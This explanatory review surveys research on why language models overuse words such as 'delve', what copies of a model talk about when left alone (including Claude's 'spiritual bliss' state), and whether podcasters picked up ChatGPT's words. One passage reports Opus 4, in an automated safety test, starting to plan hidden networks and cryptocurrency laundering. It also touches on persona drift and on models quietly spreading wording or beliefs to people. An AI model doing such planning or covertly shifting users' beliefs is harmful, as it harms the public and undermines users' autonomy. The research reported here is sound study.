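For "Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?", Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words whose increase had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept 50. They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words were also significantly more common in the model's versions than in the originals. One was "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed. "Mash" had increased tenfold but did not make the list, because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

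The raw training data was an obvious possible source of the 21 words, but Juzek and Ward could not see it. They checked news text, Wikipedia and scientific preprints instead, and found the words far less often there than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English through the workers who rate chatbot answers, and found no support for it in samples of different national varieties of English. However, most of the samples contain only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" could be missing from one by chance.

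Juzek and Ward tested whether the model's architecture was responsible for the recurring words by comparing two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The versions share an architecture, but only the Chat version has been through post-training. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is easier for a model to predict. With the Chat version, GPT-3.5's abstracts scored 0.886 and human-written ones scored 1.051. With the Base version, the scores were nearly equal, at 1.633 and 1.616. This suggests that post-training made the difference, although some other feature of AI prose could have produced the gap.

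Human feedback in post-training was another possible cause, since a model will use "delve" more if its raters like the word. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" was in the first sentence, people preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The researchers consider the experiment inconclusive and suspect that training data and model design play some part after all.

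Juzek and Ward made a more direct comparison in their 2025 follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of almost 10,000 abstracts to Llama 3.2 before and after post-training and had each version continue them. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the post-trained version's text.

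Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to approximate the workers AI companies often hire as raters. In the 4,039 usable ratings, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward argue that training on a very large number of such choices can make a model strongly favor these words even if raters prefer them only slightly.

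That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less than it first appears to. The researchers removed every abstract containing the best-known AI words, so they did not test "delve". "Nuanced" had increased more than any other word, but when the wordier abstract in a pair contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. The main test also treats the ratings as independent, although one person could supply 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error.

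Comparing a model before and after post-training also can't separate human feedback from the other things that happen in between. Juzek and Ward considered the others unlikely causes, since none was known to make a model overuse words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) has since found a case in which supervised fine-tuning apparently did. It used OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers publish a copy after every stage of training. Told to "Pick a word", the untuned model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it gave that answer in 27 of 198, and the next two stages cut the share from 14% to 7% and then 2%. (Part of the first change may be that the model was learning to answer questions at all.)

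OLMo's training examples are public, so the researchers could search them. "Serendipity" appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of those examples train the model to use software tools, including an invented one that returns random words, most often "serendipity". These examples may have caused the model's habit of using the word, but counting them doesn't prove it.

In their research review *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) still call the mechanism behind "delve" unsettled. The most likely cause is something in post-training, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown which part. Yakura and colleagues used podcasts to investigate a separate question, whether people went on to say "delve" themselves.

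### What outsiders cannot inspect

Juzek and Ward complain in both papers that companies keep their training data and feedback procedures secret. They used Llama because outsiders could not run the same tests on ChatGPT. But an open model may not have the habit researchers want to explain. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin equivalent of the "not X but Y" construction. Human writers used it 0.942 times per 10,000 characters. Models available only through their developers' paid services used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times, while ten of the 12 versions of open models used it less than 0.5 times.

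Closed models can also change while keeping the same name. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with one modified to repeat itself less, and kept the name. Anyone who had collected the service's phrases without recording dates could no longer tell which version had produced them.

An outsider could have counted how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins and found that the Nerdy setting increased the number, but identifying the training reward that caused this required OpenAI's training records. OpenAI also had a reason to investigate, because the word was easy to notice and users had complained. A slight lean in a model's political answers would draw fewer complaints, and an outsider who suspected one would depend on the developer to investigate.

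## What models say when they talk to each other

Outsiders have trouble proving from ordinary chats that a model leans towards some theme, because the user's questions shape the answers. Researchers can remove the user by connecting two copies of the same model and letting them reply to each other, a setup they call self-play. If both copies end up talking about cosmic unity, a user's interest in mysticism can't be the reason.

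Even in self-play, a researcher writes the opening instruction, which can suggest a subject. In the published examples, the first message is usually a greeting to another AI with a remark on how open-ended the conversation is. After that opening, what it is like to be an AI is an obvious topic.

### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

The best-known result appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the new model and its tests. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them an instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence, and then thanked each other profusely. The conversations almost never mentioned supernatural beings, but by turn 30 most had moved on to the subject of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often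 with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or empty space standing for silence.

Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54. The list also includes common words such as "every" and "never". The card gives no rates from other conversations for comparison, but hardly any ordinary conversation contains the word "dance" 60 times.

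The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 across 200 conversations, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, roughly 90% of the total. The spiral appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, while a "dizzy" emoji that looks like a shooting star appeared in 65.5%. The spiral's average is therefore weak evidence of a habit, or of a connection with the spirals that some chatbot users later became attached to.

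The ending also depended on making the models keep talking. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but usually hadn't reached the spiritual part.

However, Opus 4 also entered this state in automated safety tests where Anthropic gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one example, the model starts by planning hidden computer networks and cryptocurrency laundering for an auditor that is trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and it ends with lines like "The gateless gate stands open." The 13% figure is better evidence of a tendency in the model than the 90–100% figure, because nobody had invited Opus 4 to talk about whatever it liked. But it comes from long automated tests, which few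 users' conversations resemble.

### What "attractor" means here

Anthropic called the phenomenon a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The term "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it means a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays close to. A pendulum with friction, for example, ends up hanging straight down wherever you let go of it, and returns there if you nudge it. In this context, an attractor state is a set of themes or manners that long conversations with or between models tend to settle into from many starting points.

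The closest match to the mathematics of attractors comes from a simpler task, repeated paraphrasing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes earlier research in which a model paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing its own output. The output settled into alternating between two versions, a standard type of attractor called a limit cycle.

Conversations fit the term less well. Many do approach the same themes from different openings. But a transcript only gets longer, so the whole system never returns to an earlier state, and researchers have to look at features of the latest replies instead. Most experiments also stop at 20 or 30 turns, which is too early to know whether a conversation would have stayed on the same themes. Researchers have seldom tried nudging a conversation to see whether it returns to them. Ko and Geiping say they use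 the term by analogy, which seems right.

### Other models end up elsewhere

Language models don't generally drift into spiritual bliss. In informal runs from early 2026, with 30 turns and five opening prompts per model, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start designing systems and writing specifications for them, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into long strings of invented cosmic jargon.

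GPT-5.2 got a similar nudge from a system prompt that forbade the behaviour its conversations typically end in. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching decision system. With the same prompt and an instruction to talk about climbing, they stayed on climbing but ended up diagnosing chains of failures in the style of an engineering report. The style persisted even when the subject was fixed, which is useful for anyone looking for markers, because users choose the subject of most chats but rarely specify the style.

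Anthropic compared its own models on a larger scale for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and sorted the conversations by main topic and by how they ended. The figures in the table come from the card, except for two rougher ones (Opus 4's topic and Haiku 4.5's ending). Those two come from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the card, and appear to have been read off the card's charts.

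| Claude model | Most common main topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | no figure |
| Opus 4 | consciousness (about 35%) | no figure |
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness (no figure) | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | single emoji (about 65%) |
| Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

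The bliss ending disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. Emoji use also fell, from an average of 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

Opus 4's figure of about 35% is much lower than the earlier 90–100%, and the card doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure counts conversations in which the copies explored consciousness or their own existence at all. The 35% counts only those in which consciousness was the main topic, and each conversation has only one main topic. If two copies discuss consciousness for ten turns and then write poetry for twenty, the conversation could count towards the earlier figure but not the 35%. The opening instructions also differed, which may have had some effect.

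Some of the change in topic between older and newer models may come from how the conversations were categorized. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, but the "uncertainty" that replaced it is mostly uncertainty about the model's own experience. In a typical opening, one copy asks the other what its experience is like right now and requests an unrehearsed answer. Many people would call that a conversation about consciousness. The way the conversations end did change between generations.

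The trend is harder to follow in later cards because neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on self-play. The September card scores "spiritual behavior", defined as unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos, in more than 4,000 automated investigations per model. It reports no meaningful variation between models on this or its other welfare measures. That is reassuring about the settings it tested, but the investigations use set scenarios, so they can't show what two copies of Fable 5.1 would end up talking about if left alone.

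### Debates between different models

If a model pulls conversations towards its own habits, it should do so even with a partner that doesn't share them. Ko and Geiping tested this by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. One side supported a statement and the other opposed it, with arguments supplied from ProCon.org, which collects arguments for and against public policies. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models.

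To compare the replies, Ko and Geiping used a program that turned each one into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted each topic's average from the replies on that topic. Otherwise, the analysis would mostly have grouped the replies by topic.

The self-play debates started close together but moved apart as each model's debates approached their own region, which Ko and Geiping call a basin. The same thing happened when both copies of a model discussed the topic without opposing roles. Repeating some of the debates with three different random seeds led to similar regions each time.

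They also measured how separate the basins were. Take a model A and its final replies. *W*(A) is the average squared distance of those replies from their own centre, so it measures how scattered they are. For another model B, *d*²(A, B) is the average squared distance between one of A's final replies and one of B's. The basin separation score compares the nearest other model with A's own scatter:

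*S*(A) = smallest *d*²(A, B) / *W*(A)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. All were above 1, which Ko and Geiping take to mean that each model's endings are separate from its neighbour's.

Unfortunately, every model was bound to pass. The average squared distance between two groups can always be broken down as follows, where *D* is the distance between their centres:

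*d*²(A, B) = *W*(A) + *W*(B) + *D*²

Dividing by *W*(A) can't give a score below 1. Suppose two identical models each end half their debates at −1 and half at +1 on a single scale. *W* is then 1 for both. The squared distances between their endings are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so each model scores 2 even though the two are identical. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2.

A low score doesn't prove that the endings overlap, either. With 384 numbers per reply, two groups can have fairly close centres and still be easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier easily told models apart by their wording. The better evidence for basins is that debates that started from the same point separated by model, and did so again when repeated.

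### Which model gives way

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than their final replies in self-play. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, came 68% closer. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Any two speakers in the same conversation would probably show some closeness because they are answering each other's points, and the self-play replies came from separate conversations.

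Ko and Geiping then asked which model had moved. Let *s*A and *s*B be the points where A and B end up when each talks to itself, and let *m* be where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is the share of the way from *s*A to *s*B that A has travelled:

*α* = (*m* − *s*A) · (*s*B − *s*A) / |*s*B − *s*A|²

An *α* of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual ending, and 1 means that A reached it. Subtracting one model's *α* from its partner's shows which of them moved further.

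Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average *α* of 0.266, and every partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it. The gap was 0.538 with Nemotron and 0.507 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.042 with Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665, but that figure comes from only one of the 17 pairings in the results, with GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company.

*α* can also be positive without any influence. If A's self-play debate ends somewhere unusual, A's next debate on that topic will probably end somewhere more typical, and part of the difference will count as movement towards B. Models whose endings vary more from run to run will therefore look easier to influence. The repeated runs suggest that endings don't vary wildly, but those runs covered only selected self-play settings.

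Models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual ending, so a debate between two models doesn't simply end at a blend of their habits. This movement averaged around 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endings, more than the movement towards the partner.

Ko and Geiping also compared how strongly a model showed particular traits with a given partner and in self-play, where it talked to a copy of itself. A positive difference means the model showed the trait more with that partner.

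Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 1 on eight traits. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.331 in self-play (talking to another copy of itself), compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. In Anthropic's own comparison, half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations were also mainly about the conversation. The two experiments used very different set-ups, so the habit probably comes from the model. Other models also commented on the conversation more when paired with Haiku than in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the strongest effect on how much their partners flattered.

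Haiku's partner may just have been responding to it, though. If one debater remarks that the discussion has become repetitive, a relevant reply will also be about the discussion. To show that the habit had transferred, we would need to see the partner keep it up in a new conversation without Haiku, and Ko and Geiping's comparison doesn't cover that.

They also had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Models from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to drift towards neutral answers, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok's replies grew similar to its partners' in the 384-number comparison while its stated position stayed far from theirs, so even between models, similar replies did not reliably indicate agreement.

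### Why conversations settle

Jake Eaton, who interviewed the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the bliss state as "some sort of feedback loop". The writer Scott Alexander, whom Ko and Geiping cite, suggests more specifically that each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back in slightly stronger form, and that these small increases compound. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the warmth would roughly double in seven replies and grow about 17-fold in 30.

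That fits the conversations that Opus 4 could end early, which stopped at expressions of gratitude. It doesn't explain why one model drifts towards Sanskrit and another towards software specifications. Repetition also doesn't amplify every tendency. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support rather than becoming steadily more extreme.

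Another explanation is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the helpful-assistant character its developer trained. Ko and Geiping cite a study that found significant drift within eight rounds of self-chat in Llama 2, and another that found a direction in models' internal activity along which they move away from the assistant character. The movement was strongest in conversations about the model itself or with vulnerable users. When two models talk, there is no user to help, so little keeps them in the assistant role. In one informal run, a copy of Grok played a human user, and the two talked about fantasy football, video games and recipes. This result fits persona drift, because there was a "user" to assist, but it also fits a feedback loop, because a "user" who keeps changing the subject would interrupt the loop.

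Training must determine at least part of how these conversations end. Anthropic gave successive Claude models the same kind of opening, and the share of conversations with the bliss ending fell from 32% with Opus 4.1 to none in the 4.5 generation. Anthropic had not intentionally trained Opus 4 to behave this way, and the comparison doesn't show which change in training removed the behaviour.

Informal runs tested copies of OLMo from different stages of its training, with five openings per copy. A copy from late in supervised fine-tuning repeated whole paragraphs back and forth. After training on preferred answers, the conversations were more varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in calm, meditative lines. So the ending can change several times within one model's training. Training could give a model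 a slight tendency toward one kind of ending, and a long conversation without a user could then strengthen it.

### From self-play to users

If a theme keeps appearing when two copies of a model talk freely, a user who meets it in a long chat may not have introduced it. But self-play is a poor guide to how often users will meet the theme. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Opus 4, and flagged 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. About 69 of those (3.87%) were joyful explorations of consciousness. The screening looked for the model's apparent mood, so it would have missed calmer discussions of consciousness, but 69 in 250,000 is still far below the rate in self-play, where the subject came up in nearly every conversation.

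Self-play can also miss themes that users encounter, because a test that starts from a blank conversation can't detect a habit that appears only after weeks with a particular user. In about 30 informal conversations between fresh copies of GPT-4o, most ended in repetitive bullet points, usually about technology, and none produced the spiral-obsessed personas that some of its users describe. When copies that already had such a persona talked to each other, they did return to mystical language.

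A person can also get bored, change the subject or close the app, which a second copy of the model seldom does. Someone who keeps talking may answer a mystical message in mystical terms, just as Haiku's partners answered its remarks about the conversation, but that alone would not be uptake.

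## Changes in spontaneous human speech

Written data alone can't show whether people have adopted a model's phrases or had a model help write the text, as *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) also points out. Live conversation avoids most of this problem because people give unplanned answers without a model's help.

Speech has to be unscripted to count as evidence that models have influenced the speaker. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises the possibility that a politician may read out a speech written by a model. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared machine learning researchers' papers with their presentations and found signs of model influence in the presentations too, but speakers often prepare conference talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot.

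Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out, he noticed he was saying "delve" more and wondered whether other people were too. That question led to the largest study of unscripted speech. Yakura and colleagues have since enlarged it, and the July 2026 version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, or 737,083 hours.

### Scoring words and choosing episodes

The team first had to decide which words were typical of ChatGPT. They had three OpenAI models edit about 18,000 scientific abstracts, with requests such as "Please polish this text". For each word, they compared the share of edited abstracts that contained it with the share of originals that did. If *p* is such a share, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the word's score is:

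GPT score = ln(odds in edited texts) − ln(odds in originals)

A score of 0 means editing left the word about as common as before. "Delve" scored highest, at over 4, so its odds were more than 50 times higher after editing. "Boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5, so their odds were more than 12 times higher. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used, so the team calculated each score under 1,000 random weightings of the models, prompts and sources, and took the median.

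They then looked for spontaneous talk among 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. An episode needed at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice from its middle. This removed monologues but not scripted interviews, so three people also listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on fillers, repetitions, corrections and hesitations. A classifier trained on these ratings was about 90% accurate on episodes set aside for testing.

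The team transcribed every recording with the same software rather than use YouTube's own transcripts, in which "um" suddenly became more common in May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Another program checked the meaning in context of the words that models favour most, so that mentions of Taylor Swift, for example, would not count as uses of "swift".

This filter usually doesn't check an episode's introduction, because the classifier processed only 12.5 minutes from the middle. The episodes that passed average 54 minutes, and the team describes no step that removes introductions or adverts before counting words. An episode counts as containing "delve" if anyone says it even once. A host who reads out an AI-written introduction and then chats freely for an hour could therefore add to the apparent rise in spontaneous use. It isn't clear how often this happened.

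### Building the missing comparison

To tell whether ChatGPT made "delve" more common after its release in November 2022, we need to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. A synthetic control provides this kind of estimate by using a weighted mix of comparison series that the event didn't affect. Economists used the method to study California's tobacco control programme, combining data from other states to estimate what would have happened in California without it.

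Yakura's team did the same with words, which they call donors. For each word they wanted to study, they first excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning. People who take up "delve" may say "explore" less, and using "explore" as a comparison would then exaggerate the effect. (Scientific American describes an earlier version of the study that did use such synonyms.) They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids, keeping the half of the vocabulary with scores nearest zero. From what remained, they took the 100 words whose use had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT. A program then chose the weights for this calculation:

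gap = log use of "delve" − weighted average of the donors' log use

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The program picks the weights that make the gap before the release as small as possible. These weights then stay fixed, and any gap after the release is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

For "delve", the donor words with the most weight were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). Donors can be unrelated in meaning to "delve" because the method only requires that their use rose and fell as its use did. But the only reason to expect talk about Mars to keep tracking "delve" is that it did so for six years. If podcasts became more polished or promotional after 2022 for some reason unrelated to AI, "delve" and "showcase" might rise while "dose" did not.

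### Which words rose

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control, with 95% intervals.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
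| Mixed sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology podcasts. The estimates for education and business are similar but much less certain, and the other two groups show no clear effect. This pattern makes sense if people who talk about science and technology encountered ChatGPT's wording first.

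The team then tested 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts, measuring how much each word's trend relative to its control changed after the release. Of the 36 words in the top 1% by GPT score, the relative trend rose for 28 and fell for eight. The team calls a change credible if its 95% interval excludes zero, which was true of 13 of the rises and two of the falls.

"Delve" is not typical of these words. The average change for the 36 words was 0.030 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 11% more use after 18 months. The team also reports a median peak of about 50% above the control, but this overstates the usual effect because it takes each word at its highest point.

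I would put more weight on the pattern across words than on any single word.

The average change was 0.004 for the whole vocabulary, 0.013 for the top 10% by GPT score, 0.025 for the top 2% and 0.030 for the top 1%. When the team shuffled the scores among the words 1,000 times, the average for the top 1% exceeded 0.013 in about one shuffle in 20. Leaving out "delve" lowered the top 1% average from 0.030 to 0.027. A general drift in how podcasters talk would produce this pattern only if it favoured the same style of word as ChatGPT.

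### Tests on other words and other dates

A placebo test applies a method where there should be no effect, to see whether it finds one. Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 donor words for "delve" as if ChatGPT had favoured it and built a control for it from the remaining donors. They then divided the gap between the word and its control after ChatGPT's release by the gap before. None of the 100 had as large a ratio as "delve". "Delve" therefore ranks first of 101 words, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.010, the lowest this test can produce.

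So the method doesn't routinely produce gaps this large for ordinary words, although the test can't rule out some other cause that affected "delve" at about the same time. Use of "delve" still rose by about half without the ten shows that used it most, so the result doesn't depend on a few shows.

The team also repeated the analysis with the assumed release date shifted month by month. For 28 earlier dates, each with an 18-month follow-up that ended before ChatGPT existed, the average change for the 36 words was close to zero (0.0004). The average rose to 0.033 when the window reached the real launch and peaked at 0.042 for September 2023. This is evidence against the idea that use of these words had already been accelerating for years.

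This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team had fitted the synthetic controls to all six years before the release, and a good fit keeps the gaps in those years small, so some of the flatness comes from the fitting itself. The 28 dates also draw on overlapping stretches of the same data, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests. Comparing the words ChatGPT favours with the rest of the vocabulary avoids the fitting problem, because every word's control was fitted to the earlier years in the same way.

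### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. By the winter of 2025–2026, its estimated use was below the synthetic control in all five groups, but the interval for the difference excludes zero only in the mixed sample. "Delve" has clearly lost its gains, but the evidence that people now use it less than they would have without ChatGPT is weaker. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

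Speakers may have dropped "delve" because it had come to sound like AI. They may also have encountered it less often because newer models use it less. Yakura's team think both factors contributed.

The models' word choices have changed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts, it raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold. GPT-4 Turbo raised them 100-fold and GPT-4o 40-fold, while GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 times their original level. *Beyond Via* (2026) also found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

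*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, attributes the fall of "delve" in writing to these changes. The word appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 tokens in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The paper argues that authors trying to avoid sounding like AI would have dropped the other well-known markers too, yet "underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23.

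The timing of the decline in "delve" suggests that writers also began avoiding words associated with ChatGPT. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that the word began to fall in the abstracts of scientific preprints in April 2024, just after researchers published lists of words ChatGPT overuses and before GPT-4o came out in May. "Significant", which had attracted less attention as an AI word, kept rising.

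GPT-4o also still heavily overused "delve", so switching to it could not by itself have returned the word to its old level. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which left little time to use it if papers for the 2026 conference were due in September, as they were for 2021. Some writers will have used other companies' models, but writers were probably already deleting "delve", or telling chatbots not to use it, before the models stopped overusing it.

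People have a reason to avoid sounding like a model. Mezeklieva reviews an experiment in which readers rated the same creative writing as less enjoyable and lower in quality when they believed that a model had written it or helped. In her own experiment, she asked people to edit a news article to make it more convincing as human writing. Each edited version went to the next participant, who had to distinguish it from the output of a simulated model that had learned from the earlier edits.

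Participants found more changes to make in every planned round. Their vocabulary became less varied, but the complexity of their sentences did not change as much. The experiment shows that people can make their wording less AI-like when asked, but not how often they do so unasked or whether they can do it in conversation, where there is no time to edit.

Avoidance doesn't fully explain the podcast results either. According to Geng and Trotta, the lists that researchers published in spring 2024 included "meticulous" and "showcasing", yet the use of "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated in speech. Perhaps only "delve" became famous enough for podcasters to avoid.

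In the conference papers, "showcase" had returned to its earlier level by 2026, but podcasters kept saying it. That is what we would expect if they had picked up the word, because a habit can outlast its source. "Underscore" became about ten times as common in the papers but credibly less common in the podcasts. Different people produced the papers and the podcasts, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Enfield's point that a speaker needs a motive to say a word as well as having heard it.

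### The same shows before and after

*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, by Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, analyzes a smaller but better-controlled sample of 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. The sample has equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022, so new shows can't explain the results. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the sample. Fourteen of those became more frequent and six became less frequent, with a weighted average rise of about 23%. Synonyms of the AI-associated words rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

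The rise in "delve" was not significant either. The word rose by 47%, almost exactly what Yakura's team found in the larger study, but it occurred only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones, too few to rule out chance. "Boast" rose in both studies. The results conflict for "crucial", which fell significantly in the smaller study, by 25%, and rose credibly in the larger one. "Align" rose significantly, but people on technology podcasts now talk a lot about aligning AI with human values.

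The amount of talk can also differ when the number of episodes is equal. Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one. A word that he and his guests already used more than other speakers would seem to become more common even if nobody's speech had changed.

Anderson and colleagues do not attribute the rise to AI, because "there is no counterfactual". They say a stronger case would require following individual speakers over time, recording how much AI-generated language they encounter, and seeing how their word choices change.

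### Were the words rising anyway?

Many of the words that models overuse were already becoming more common before 2022. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest that models may be amplifying changes that people had started. Expressions also become popular without AI, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the mid-2000s. Human raters may have liked words that were coming into fashion, and models trained on their ratings may have spread those words further.

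Yakura and colleagues answer with their test of earlier dates and a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned the words a chatbot used. Random assignment establishes the direction of influence for the people in the experiment, but it can't show where podcasters got their words.

The synthetic control accounts for a steady trend, because a word whose use was already rising is compared with a control that rises too. It is less reliable when growth suddenly accelerates. New expressions often spread slowly at first and then quickly, and a control matched to the slow years would miss the change. One word might by coincidence have started to spread quickly just as ChatGPT appeared, but this is less plausible for 13 words, unless they all belonged to one fashion, such as a taste for corporate language. That explanation would also have to account for why the use of "delve" collapsed so soon after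 it took off.

Amplifying an existing trend is a form of influence. If ChatGPT made a word spread twice as fast, some people use that word today because of ChatGPT, even though the trend began without it. The same would be true of a belief that was already spreading.

### What the podcasts leave open

Both studies cover only English, and people who host or appear on podcasts have chosen to talk in public. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found a rise in written news in other languages, which doesn't show that speech in those languages changed too.

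The period was also unusual because, for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, most chatbot users were using GPT-3.5, whose writing was very distinctive. Users have since spread across many models, and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the old markers. The sociologist James Evans told Scientific American that word counts will become less useful for this kind of study as models mature.

Neither team knew whether any particular speaker used ChatGPT. A podcaster could have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot drafted or from a guest. Yakura's team simulated a network of 2,000 speakers and found that one source connected to at most 10% of them also changed the wording of people who had no contact with it. The podcast data are therefore evidence that the words spread through a population, but they don't establish that speakers picked them up independently.

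These changes in speech are not evidence about belief, because using "delve" doesn't express an opinion. Yakura and colleagues ask what "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread in the same way, and Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" as words do. But a person can pick up "delve" without noticing because nothing else they think depends on it, whereas a new opinion about vaccines may conflict with their existing beliefs, giving them a reason to notice and resist it.

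## Experiments on word adoption and belief change

Yakura and colleagues chose the chatbot's words in their laboratory experiment so, unlike in the podcasts, they knew exactly which words each person had encountered.

### A picture game with a chatbot

The team had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures, read the chatbot's description of one of them, and picked the matching picture. The participant then described the right picture aloud. The team had secretly told the chatbot which word to use from pairs of synonyms such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant saw nine of the chosen words, four times each.

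After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Then, without the chatbot, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, though they could also use both or neither. During the game the figures had been 61% and 17%, so most of the effect remained after the break. When participants had to choose one of the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

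The team asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 (3%) mentioned its choice of words, and most of those 15 attributed it to regional or personal style.

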